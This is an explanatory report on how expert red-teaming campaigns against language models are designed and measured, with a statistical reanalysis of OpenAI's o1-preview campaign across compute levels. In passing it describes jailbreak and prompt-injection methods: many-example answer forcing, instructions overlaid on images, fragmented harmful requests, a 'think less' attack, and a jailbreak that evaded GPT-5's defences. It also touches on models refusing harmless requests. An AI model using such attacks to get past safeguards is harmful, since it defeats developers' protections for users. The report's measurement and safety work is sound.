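# Expert red-teaming of language models: how campaigns are designed and what they can show

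## What expert red-teaming is and how its results can be biased

Red-teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail or break its rules, in order to learn how it fails. The term comes from the military. By the 1960s, the US armed forces were using it for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). In computer security, a red team thinks through a system's weaknesses as an adversary would. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now red-team their models before release and summarise the findings in "system cards", public documents that accompany a new model. In expert red-teaming, the organiser picks testers for their skill in attacking models or their knowledge of a dangerous field.

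The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, defines red-teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. But when Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises and the research literature, they found no agreement on the scope or structure of red-teaming, or on how to judge its success.

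### The basic terms

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on OpenAI models using a harmless task, arithmetic problems. The attacker could write anything between two marks in the prompt, and the instructions told the model to disregard that text. In one version, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42 regardless of the problem.

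In a hypothetical test, a person takes the attacker's place and the user asks for 23 plus 58. The tester first writes, between the marks, that the answer has to be 42, but the model replies 81. The tester then fills the space with two hundred worked sums that all come out at 42, and the model replies 42.

The *target* is the model in one exact version and configuration, including any hidden instructions and settings. Wrong sums are the *harm category*, the class of forbidden output for which the organiser counts results together. In real campaigns, harm categories include self-harm and extremist content. The two hundred false sums serve as a *jailbreak*, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to withhold. A *universal jailbreak* works across many harmful requests to the same target. A *transfer attack* is one that a tester found on one target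 and replays on another. The *judge* is the person or system that decides whether an attack succeeded, which is easy when the only question is whether the reply was 42. A *campaign* is one such effort with a set scope, group of testers, target and period. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in much the same way.

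The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. If the tester tries ten sums once each and gets 42 on three of them, the rate is 30%. With twenty tries at each sum, the tester may get 42 at least once on nine of the ten, which makes the rate 90% even though the target has not changed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates are usually of this second kind, the fraction of goals that the attacker met, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. A rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows the attacks, the number of attempts allowed and the judge.

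*Inference-time compute*, one of the target model's settings, is the computation a model uses to answer, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and developers let users choose how much of this it does, for instance through a "reasoning effort" setting. More inference-time compute often improves answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual inference-time compute, and scores rose substantially on tests of mathematics, cybersecurity and expert knowledge.

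The amount of compute a model spends on reasoning can also change how well it resists attack. In the arithmetic experiments of Zaremba and colleagues, attacks generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases they almost never succeeded at the highest compute levels tested. But when the attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack work better, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern. On requests for harmful information, where it is often debatable whether a reply breaks the rules, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. A red-teaming result therefore applies to a model at the compute level tested, and may not hold at others.

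### Kinds of tester

Attack specialists know how to get round a model's safeguards, while domain experts can judge whether its output would actually help someone build a weapon or hurt a patient. One person may not have both skills. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic staff taught those experts how to jailbreak the models. Microsoft's red team has needed help with domain knowledge instead. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes bringing in specialists to assess content that neither the team nor a language model could evaluate, and names medicine and cybersecurity among the difficult fields.

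Paid crowdworkers, recruited through online platforms, are cheaper and more numerous than experts. They usually work under time pressure, and Feffer and colleagues found that this tended to keep them in areas where harmful output was easy to get, so areas that are harder to attack may go untested. Experts generally had more time and explored in more detail, but they brought their own priorities. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends recruiting beyond the traditional settings because any narrow group of testers has its biases.

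Automated attackers are language models prompted or trained to attack other models. OpenAI trained one, GPT-Red, against a varied population of defending models that were learning at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, then tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page. GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors had. This is a strong result on one kind of attack, but it is hard to draw a general ranking of machines and people from it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that an automated method may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, at a very different cost per attempt, and that entrants in open competitions range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced. A method that beats the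 average entrant may therefore not beat the best.

Any of these testers can work inside the developer or outside it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that large developers use both internal and external specialists before release. Internal teams can start earlier and see things that a company would not show outsiders. External testers' findings are more credible because the testers have less stake in a good result. When versions are being compared, an employee is also more likely to know which one is new and what colleagues expect of it.

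### Discovery and measurement

A campaign may be used for discovery, which means finding failures that nobody knew about, or for measurement, which means assessing how resistant a target is or which of two targets is more resistant.

When the goal is discovery, one genuine example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused when a tester typed a request for illegal content, but it often complied when the testers laid the same sort of instruction over an image as text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not need a success rate to show this weakness. The finding would hold even if the team's most gifted member had needed forty attempts and a tip from a colleague.

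All of those things matter when the result is a number to be compared with others. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity, which statisticians call the *estimand*. Here it might be the probability that an attacker with given skills and resources gets harmful help on a request drawn from a given range. They compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. The comparison would be invalid if the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three. Comparisons of attack success rates, they argue, often have a similar mismatch, because the two rates were measured with different numbers of attempts or different definitions of success.

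Discovering risks and measuring safety call for conflicting designs. Microsoft's work on Bing Chat in 2022 and 2023, which the Frontier Model Forum describes, was well designed for discovery. More than 20 specialists first explored the raw GPT-4 model to find as many risks as they could. More than 50 people then tested the product in weekly sprints, and the team changed its priorities to pursue new risks as they turned up. The weekly number of failures would not be a reliable guide to trends in safety, because the product, the priorities and the testers' knowledge were all changing at the same time. Microsoft did not regard the sprints as a substitute for measurement at scale, and used the examples they produced as seeds for measurement datasets.

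A strict measurement design has the opposite weakness. It fixes the requests, the effort and the definition of success in advance, so a tester who notices something strange outside the listed categories has to leave it alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly note that safety benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, measure notions of harm that already exist. To test whether a model could run a spoken scam from start to finish, Microsoft's team had to build the scam by connecting the model to speech software and supplying it with persuasion techniques.

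*Application*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, compares two ways to divide fifty hours of testing. Fifty testers can each spend an hour across many kinds of attack, or five experts can each spend ten hours on a single kind. The larger group covers more ground, but the experts produce harder attacks, which are needed to distinguish between two models that both resist easy ones. For standardised measurement, the chapter recommends a written specification of categories, coverage, difficulty and scoring. It regards free exploration as useful mainly for generating attacks.

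Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, then ran simulations in which an automated attacker followed different instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. This suggests that the results of two campaigns with different instructions could differ almost as much as the results for two different models. The simulations used AI attackers and mostly open models, so the figures may not apply to human experts.

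### Four sources of bias

When the aim is measurement, the people involved can still bias the comparison, even if the requests and instructions are the same for every target.

| Source of bias | Example | Design choice that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | A tester who believes the target is the strongest version gives up after five attempts instead of twenty. | Blinding: hiding from testers which target they face |
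| Order | A tester attacks model A first and model B second, and B falls sooner because the tester has had practice. | Random order of testing |
| Differences between testers | The best tester on the team happens to get model A, which then looks weak. | Random assignment of testers, and rotation between targets |
| Inconsistent judging | One judge counts a vague set of instructions as harmful and another lets it pass. | One written standard for all targets, and judges who do not know the target |

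Testers' expectations about a model affect how hard they try, and a success rate doesn't record effort. If a tester stops early, the campaign logs the attack as one the model resisted. An analyst can't correct for this by assuming that expectations shift effort in one direction, because some testers will treat a model with a strong reputation as a challenge and try harder. Zaremba and colleagues hid the compute level from the human testers in their campaign on o1-preview, and one of their stated reasons was to keep effort consistent.

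There is some direct evidence of order effects. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who probed language models for stereotypes about their own group struggled at first, then quickly developed sophisticated strategies once one attack had worked. *Carry-over* is whatever a tester learns on an earlier target and brings to a later one. Professionals start with more skill and probably improve less steeply than these participants did, but they also have to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, making the later target look stronger.

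Skill varies widely even among people who call themselves red-teamers, and the Frontier Model Forum says the results of manual testing depend on the prober's creativity. Collecting more attacks from the same people does little to correct for this, because a hundred attacks by one tester all depend on that tester's skill. In a small expert team, one unusually able member can determine which model appears worse.

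AI judges can disagree widely about whether an attack succeeded. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five AI judges from different developers to score the same 6,840 attack attempts. The most lenient towards the targets, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked 20.0% of the attempts as harmful, while the strictest, GPT-6 Astra Pro, marked 66.5%. The study counted a jailbreak only when at least four of the five agreed. The 2026 simulations by Feffer and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as their only judge, so their absolute success rates, as opposed to the comparisons between instructions, might well have been higher with another judge. Using human judges doesn't easily solve this problem, because Zaremba and colleagues found that human evaluators also often struggled to agree on whether a reply to a harmful request broke the rules.

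A judge who is equally strict with every target at least preserves their ranking. Mistakes that depend on the target do more damage. They could arise, for example, if one model refuses in long, helpful-sounding text. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge tends to miss real failures in one system and to see failures that aren't there in the other. The expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%, even though the systems are equally vulnerable.

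## One campaign in detail: forty testers and five compute levels

Zaremba and colleagues mostly attacked OpenAI's reasoning models with automated methods, but they also ran one campaign with human experts. It tested whether o1-preview, an early reasoning model, resists people better when it reasons for longer. The campaign combined blinding, random order and rotation of testers, so it is a good case for judging how much these precautions achieve. The published account is only two paragraphs and a small table, but it includes enough numbers to check the conclusions.

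### How the campaign worked

Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of inference-time compute, numbered from 1 (the lowest) to 5. They tried to make it break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremist content and self-harm, which require the model to refuse or answer safely. Expert human judges decided whether each attack had succeeded.

The organisers did not tell the testers which level they faced, and randomised the order of the levels. They also rotated testers across batches of work to expose the model to a variety of tactics. Only the compute setting changed between levels, so a difference between them is easier to interpret than a difference between two models trained differently.

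In the search phase, testers kept attacking each level until they had found 20 new prompts that worked on it or had tried 100 in total. The paper describes the prompts as evenly distributed, presumably over the four harm categories, which would mean five per category. Reviewers checked that the successful attacks were varied and severe. Each level's result was the average number of attempts per success, so a higher number means a more robust model.

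In the replay phase, the organisers tried every successful prompt on the four levels other than the one where testers had found it. Each level received 80 prompts, 20 from each of the other four. The organisers scored each level by the share of these transfer attacks that worked, so a lower score means a more robust model.

| Compute level | Average attempts per success | 95% interval (added) | Successful transfer attacks (80 prompts) | 95% interval (added) |
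|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 7 to 17 | 36% | 27% to 47% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 11 to 26 | 30% | 21% to 41% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 10 to 24 | 21% | 14% to 31% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 10 to 24 | 20% | 13% to 30% |
| 5 | 22.6 | 15 to 35 | 19% | 12% to 29% |

The averages and percentages come from the paper. The intervals, and all the tests and intervals given below for this campaign, are additional calculations from the paper's figures.

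Zaremba and colleagues concluded that the lowest level is clearly the weakest and that the highest is the most resistant to direct attack. They described the top three levels as similar on transfer attacks.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

This campaign fixed the number of successes at 20 per level and measured how many attempts they took, whereas most red-teaming results come from counting the successes in a fixed number of attempts. Multiplying each level's average number of attempts per success by 20 gives about 220 attempts at level 1 and 452 at level 5, and the total for all five levels is about 1,640. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, that chance was roughly 9.1% at level 1 and 4.4% at level 5.

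Statisticians call this inverse sampling, and it suits rare events. If the testers had made only 50 attempts at level 5, they would have had about a 10% chance of finding no successes, and a result of zero would have been little evidence of how robust the model was. Fixing the number of successes also gives every level about the same relative precision, which depends mainly on that number. It helped the replay phase too, because each level contributed the same number of prompts.

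The drawback is that more robust models take more work to test. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 20 successes would take about 20,000 attempts. An organiser would probably have to set a limit, so some searches would end without a success. Averaging only the successful searches would then make the model look weaker than it is.

A smaller version of this problem may affect the o1-preview figures. Zaremba and colleagues do not say whether testers could give up on a request or, if they could, whether those attempts were counted. If testers abandoned more requests at level 5, and the organisers left those attempts out, a success at level 5 actually took more than 22.6 attempts on average.

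The review for variety could also have affected the averages. A real attacker who finds one trick that works can keep using it. If the reviewers rejected near-copies, the testers could not do this, and the rule would have hindered them most at the weakest level, where a single trick might otherwise have supplied many of the 20 successes. In that case the campaign understated the gap between level 1 and the rest. The paper does not report how many prompts the reviewers rejected.

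### How much of the difference could be chance

To estimate the uncertainty roughly, suppose that every attempt at a given level has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. The number of attempts up to and including the first success then follows a geometric distribution. If its mean is m, its standard deviation is the square root of m(m − 1), which is nearly as large as the mean. At level 5, where the mean is 22.6, the standard deviation is about 22, so one success might take two attempts and the next fifty.

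With 20 successes per level, the standard error of the mean is about 2.3 attempts at level 1 and 4.9 at level 5. The number of attempts cannot fall below one and has a long upper tail, so the ratio of the means, on a logarithmic scale, is a better way to compare levels. The standard error of the logarithm of each mean is the square root of (1 − p)/20, or roughly 0.22.

Level 5 took 2.05 times as many attempts to break as level 1, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.7. If the two levels were equally robust, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the model is more robust with the most compute than with the least, but the interval is too wide to show whether the advantage is small or large.

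The levels in between are much harder to tell apart. Level 5 took 1.42 times as many attempts per success as level 4, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.6, and the differences between level 5 and levels 2 and 3 are just as uncertain. Level 5 had the highest average, but the data do not establish that it is more resistant to direct attack than levels 2, 3 and 4. If the true averages for levels 4 and 5 were those observed, a campaign would need about 120 successes per level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 2,700 attempts at level 5 alone.

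In a trend test across all five levels, attempts increased by about 15% for each step up in compute, with an interval from almost zero to 31%. This result is only just consistent with the paper's general claim.

The simple model probably makes the figures look more certain than they are. Some requests are harder than others, and successes by the same tester tend to resemble each other, which adds variation that the model ignores. If the real variance were about 45% larger than assumed, the interval comparing levels 1 and 5 would include the possibility of no difference. But testers who learn from each failure become more likely to succeed, which has the opposite effect of making the number of attempts less variable. The record of attempts behind each of the 100 successes would show which effect was larger.

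For the transfer attacks, the published percentages correspond to 29 successes out of 80 at level 1 and 15 out of 80 at level 5. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with an interval from 4 to 31. Under Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would have a probability of about 2% if the true success rate were the same at both levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same test to compare rates of disallowed content between two models.

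Levels 3, 4 and 5 had 17, 16 and 15 successes. If the three targets were identical, chance alone would produce a wider spread about nine times in ten. The data therefore provide no evidence of a difference between the levels, though the levels may not be equal. The interval for the difference between levels 3 and 5 runs from a 10-point advantage for level 3 to a 15-point advantage for level 5, so a real benefit from the extra compute could easily have gone unnoticed.

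These transfer calculations treat the 80 prompts at each level as separate samples, although any two levels share 60 of their prompts. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would probably give narrower intervals, but the paper does not include the data needed to do so.

### Why the transfer rates are not like for like

The other 20 prompts cause a more serious problem. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had beaten levels 2 to 5, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had beaten levels 1 to 4. If level 5 is harder to beat, the prompts that beat it are probably stronger, and they were used against level 1 but not against level 5. Level 5's set instead included prompts that only had to beat level 1, the weakest target.

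There is good evidence that attacks differ in this way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute, in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models. The organisers then took the attacks that had succeeded against each model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had worked on more robust models tended to work on many of the others, and the organisers suggest measuring an attack's strength by how well it transfers.

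OpenAI met the same problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. One test replayed conversations that human red-teamers had found while working with particular OpenAI models, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI (2025) noted that this was to be expected, since the prompts targeted its own models. It added that the comparison was not strictly like for like because other models may have weaknesses the prompts did not test.

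In the o1-preview campaign, the 20 prompts that differ between levels 1 and 5 could account for the whole gap in their results. Suppose that 15 of the 60 shared prompts worked on level 1 and 15 worked on level 5. If 14 of the 20 prompts from level 5 worked on level 1, and none of the 20 from level 1 worked on level 5, the totals would be 29 and 15, as published. This is an extreme case, but the published totals do not rule it out.

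The flaw probably does not explain the whole gap, because if compute made no difference, the prompts found on each level would be equally strong on average and the two sets of 80 would be comparable. The transfer results are therefore still evidence that compute matters, but they likely exaggerate how much. The direction of the distortion is not certain, though, because attacks that need some reasoning to work, like the arithmetic attack that asked for seven times the correct answer, might be unusually weak against level 1 if testers found them on level 5.

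A 25-cell table of every source level against every target level, with the results for 20 prompts in each cell, would settle most of this. Readers could compare levels 1 and 5 on the 60 prompts that came from the other three levels. OpenAI has already run the replays for 20 of the 25 cells, so it could publish most of the table without new testing.

The five missing cells are replays on the level where a prompt was found. They matter because a prompt that worked once may fail on the next run. If prompts from level 5 worked only 40% of the time when replayed on level 5, a 36% success rate on another level would mean they had lost little in the transfer. The agent competition's published table includes these same-model replays, and they have the table's highest success rates.

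With 20 prompts in each cell, the success rate for a single cell would be noisy. A cell with 6 successes would have a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. The comparison over 60 shared prompts would be much more reliable. An analyst could also fit a model that jointly estimates the strength of each set of prompts and the robustness of each compute level.

### What the published account leaves out

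Neither the main text nor the appendix gives results by harm category. Extra reasoning may help with illicit behaviour, where the model has to work out what a request is for, and do little for erotic content. The campaign was too small to test this well. With five successes per category at each level, an average of 16 attempts per success would have an interval from about 7 to 37.

Zaremba and colleagues report that they hid the compute level, but not how they disguised the longer wait for an answer at higher levels, which could have let testers guess the level. They also don't say whether the judges knew which level had produced a reply. A judge who expected more compute to be safer might have been more lenient with unclear replies from level 5. This would lower the transfer rate at level 5 and raise its number of attempts, both in the direction the paper's argument predicts.

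There are no figures for how many testers worked on each level, or how many of the 20 successes at a level came from the same person. These numbers would show whether the rotation worked. It is also unclear whether each transfer attack was tried once or several times.

The five levels are the amounts of compute the organisers requested. The paper does not report how much the model used during the campaign, which can differ from the amount requested, and attackers can exploit the difference. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "think less" attack, built on a prompt that human red-teamers found, which makes a model reason less before it answers. It worked well on the smaller o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. They also found that, at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on cases with a typical amount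 of reasoning. In the longest cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to cause deliberately.

### Later evidence on compute and robustness

When OpenAI released the paper in January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues called its evidence preliminary, and their summary did not list the human campaign among the attacks. The paper's automated tests gave mixed results on harmful requests. When the researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests, robustness rose almost steadily with compute, but the automated attacker succeeded quickly at every compute level. Zaremba and colleagues attributed those quick successes to the grader, which counted some answers as harmful even though OpenAI's policies may have allowed them. The human campaign used expert judges and found a moderate benefit, so the choice of judge may explain part of the difference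 in results.

Most later studies have used fixed prompts or automated attacks, so they do not repeat the human campaign, but they give a better idea of when extra reasoning helps. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 openly available reasoning models and controlled the length of their reasoning directly, by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also became better at keeping a secret in its instructions. Longer reasoning had no clear benefit on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

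This may be because the rule is clearer in some tasks than in others. In the injection test, the prompt included a rule to ignore any other instructions, and longer reasoning gives the model more chance to identify and apply that rule. The rule for harmful requests is less clear, and longer reasoning does not remove the ambiguity. All four harm categories in the o1-preview campaign involve this ambiguity, so the benefit seen in that campaign is somewhat surprising given these results. It might come from o1-preview's training, or from human testers adapting to the model's replies.

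Wu and colleagues also showed that the benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. When they judged the reasoning text itself, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For injected instructions, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20%. Every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the chance of at least one harmful token in a text of length L is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L, which approaches certainty as L grows. This matters little in practice for injected instructions, since the attacker wants to change the final answer, but it can matter a lot for harmful requests, because dangerous instructions are just as useful in the reasoning. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users, so the campaign's results should not be applied to models that display theirs.

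Longer reasoning does help models handle some harmful requests safely, especially when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that splits a harmful request into fragments, none of which states it in full, and asks a neutral question that requires the model to combine them. When the prompt contained only the fragments and the question, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b avoided fully harmful answers 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. When the fragments were scattered through a text of 64,000 tokens, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%.

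On the short prompts, most of the gain came at the first step up in effort, much as in the transfer results for o1-preview, where the top three levels were nearly the same. On the long text, the model was still improving at the highest setting. The amount of compute needed therefore seems to depend on how much work it takes to understand the request. The reasoning of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, supports this. At low effort, 73% of its answers were failures in which it put the fragments together without identifying the result as harmful. At high effort, this fell to 13%.

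A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more of everything. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four openly available models on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that looked suspicious, comparing each model's usual answer with reasoning on and off. In every test, the decision to refuse or comply stayed the same for at least 70% of the prompts. No model improved on both kinds of request with reasoning on. Reasoning made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both, while the other three models tended to comply more with both.

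Ri and colleagues argue that whether these models refuse is largely determined before they start to reason. A simple classifier given a model's internal state at the first token of reasoning could predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, and forcing the models to reason past their usual stopping point made little difference.

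This limits what the o1-preview campaign can show, because its testers only tried to obtain forbidden content. If o1-preview became more cautious about all requests at higher compute levels, the testers would have needed more attempts and fewer attacks would have transferred, as reported. Testing harmless requests in the same four categories at every level would have shown whether the model was getting better at distinguishing them from harmful ones.

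The benefit of compute also seems to depend on how robust the model already is. OpenAI tested a version of o1 that accepts images on pictures altered to mislead such models, and at the highest compute level the attacks still succeeded 39% of the time, down from 46%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, suggest that a model can use reasoning to resist an attack only if its training has prepared it to make sense of the altered input. They tested this by making the image-processing part of an open reasoning model more robust. Extra reasoning had helped the original model very little, but it helped the modified one significantly. If the same holds for text, the gain from level 1 to level 5 comes partly from o1-preview's safety training, and a model with weaker training might gain less.

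Results from developers' own models are mixed as well. In the agent competition, switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the evidence on inference-time compute inconclusive. When OpenAI tested Claude models in 2025, the models did better on one of the jailbreak tests with reasoning switched off, although reasoning models tended to perform best across the whole exercise.

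In the GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026, OpenAI still maintained that reasoning allows its models to follow its policies and better resist attempts to bypass safety rules. But when it reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, it pointed to new safety training techniques. Comparisons between successive models cannot separate the effect of such training from that of longer reasoning, but the o1-preview campaign could, because it tested a single model at all five compute levels.

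## Choosing harm categories, model versions and instructions

The o1-preview campaign covered four kinds of forbidden content on a single model. OpenAI made those choices before the first attack, and blinding or randomisation afterwards could not make the results apply to fraud, malware or another model. Feffer and colleagues noted in their 2024 review that red teams seem aware they will not explore everything a model could do wrong. The organiser therefore has to decide what to leave out.

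### From threats to testable hypotheses

Organisers usually start with threat modelling, a structured way of identifying, analysing and ranking risks. Ahmad and colleagues suggest beginning each area of testing by asking what could go wrong, who would suffer, and who or what would cause it. At OpenAI, internal teams set the initial priorities because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities to expect. They also consider where earlier models broke the rules and how people are likely to use the product. External experts then refine or widen the list. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

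The white paper pairs areas of testing with example questions, some of which are much easier to answer than others. Testers can find out whether the model refuses to support violence and self-harm by collecting its replies. For cybersecurity, the question is whether the model changes the speed or cost of an attack, or the expertise it requires. Counting jailbreaks is not enough to answer this, because testers also need to compare the results with what attackers can do without the model.

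The question of whether a model can reveal private information, or help someone find it, is too broad to test directly. Suppose the organiser is worried about a person with no technical skill who wants a former partner's new address. The harm category could be "locating a private individual". The hypothesis could be that the new model, with web search switched on, gives a usable address within ten attempts less often than the current model does. This narrower question specifies the attacker, the victim, the target and the effort allowed, and the results could prove the hypothesis wrong. It also affects who should do the testing, since a specialist with custom attack software would be testing a different threat.

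OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a threat model for biological weapons with two pathways, in which the model could help novices make and use known biological threats or help experts create and modify them. From this, OpenAI derived three categories of content. Weaponisation covers help with no likely legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, growing or stabilising a self-replicating agent. Low-risk dual use covers general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and to avoid detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A success rate that merged the first two categories would be hard to interpret, because high-risk dual use also includes work that vaccine researchers do.

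A test may not closely match its threat model, even when the threat model is clear. OpenAI expected that causing severe harm would take weeks or months of persistent probing. In one campaign, 19 testers with PhDs in biology spent ten days looking for jailbreaks through the API, the interface that developers' software uses to reach the model. The campaign suited its stated aim of finding out what attackers could get in a short time. But a jailbreak found by a biologist does not show that a novice would have known what to ask for or noticed a mistake in the answer. Ten days without a jailbreak also would not rule out success after three months.

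Some failures fall outside any list of categories. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature, for example, found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. When no existing policy covers such a finding, OpenAI decides whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model. In a measurement campaign, the organiser can log these findings separately and wait until the next campaign to add a category, so that the definition of success stays the same throughout the current one.

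### What each level of access can show

The same attack can succeed or fail depending on which safeguards are running. Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access and distinguish model-level safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, from system-level safeguards, such as separate software that checks prompts and replies.

| Access | What a successful attack shows | What it leaves open |
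|---|---|---|
| Pre-release snapshot without safeguards | The model has an ability or tendency that safeguards must control | Whether the planned safeguards will work |
| Pre-release model with partial safeguards | An attacker can get past the model's refusal training | Whether a separate filter would catch the output |
| Pre-release model with model-level and system-level safeguards | An attacker can get past both the refusals and the filters | Whether monitoring and account bans would stop the attacker in practice |
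| Deployed product | Users can get the output now | Whether someone has already used it, and whether the next update will fix it |

Failed attacks are also harder to interpret when testers use an early snapshot without safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues point out that models at this stage are harder to use and less helpful, and generally do not show their full abilities. If testers get nothing dangerous from the snapshot, the finished model may still be dangerous.

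The GPT-5 results show how much the access level matters. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content. One jailbreak evaded every layer of defence, and OpenAI was patching it when the system card came out. OpenAI said that an attacker developing that jailbreak would in practice have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. The institute had information that the public lacks, including the monitor's design and its reasoning, so an outsider would probably have needed longer to find the jailbreak.

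On Gray Swan's testing platform, people made 28,367 attempts to get biological weapons content from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, ten for each of six types of jailbreak. It concluded that two were grading errors and that its monitor would have blocked the other 58. If the examples were representative, the monitor could still miss up to about 5% of genuine jailbreaks (the upper end of a 95% interval, calculated here from the 58 cases). This kind of review is also weaker evidence than a live test, in which a blocked attacker can change the prompt and try again.

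The model being tested may also change during a campaign. In one of OpenAI's biology campaigns, a minority of the testing used earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 across several checkpoints. Testing early versions is sensible for discovery because developers can fix problems sooner. In a measurement campaign, however, the result is an average over several versions, some of which the public will never use. Recording the exact version with every attack lets analysts report results for the final version separately.

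Baselines also change. When OpenAI compares a new model with an older one still in use, it tests the latest version of the older model, so the figures may differ slightly from those published at launch. The comparison is fair at the time of testing, but readers cannot safely combine results from two system cards to compare models that OpenAI never tested together.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also used regression testing, which means retrying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to see whether old weaknesses have come back. But a developer can train a model against attacks it already knows about, so a good result is little evidence about new ones. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming.

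### How OpenAI organised the GPT-5 programme

More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, concentrating on its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI sorted the campaigns into three groups: pre-deployment research on an internal testing platform, tests of the safeguards on developers' API access, and tests of the safeguards inside ChatGPT. The main topics were violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection and biological weapons.

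Each campaign was meant to contribute to one specific hypothesis about GPT-5's safety. For violent attack planning, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement compared GPT-5 with o3 without knowing which was which. For prompt injection, two outside groups spent two weeks testing ChatGPT's connections to services such as email and reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. Separate automated tests covered prompt injection against the model alone.

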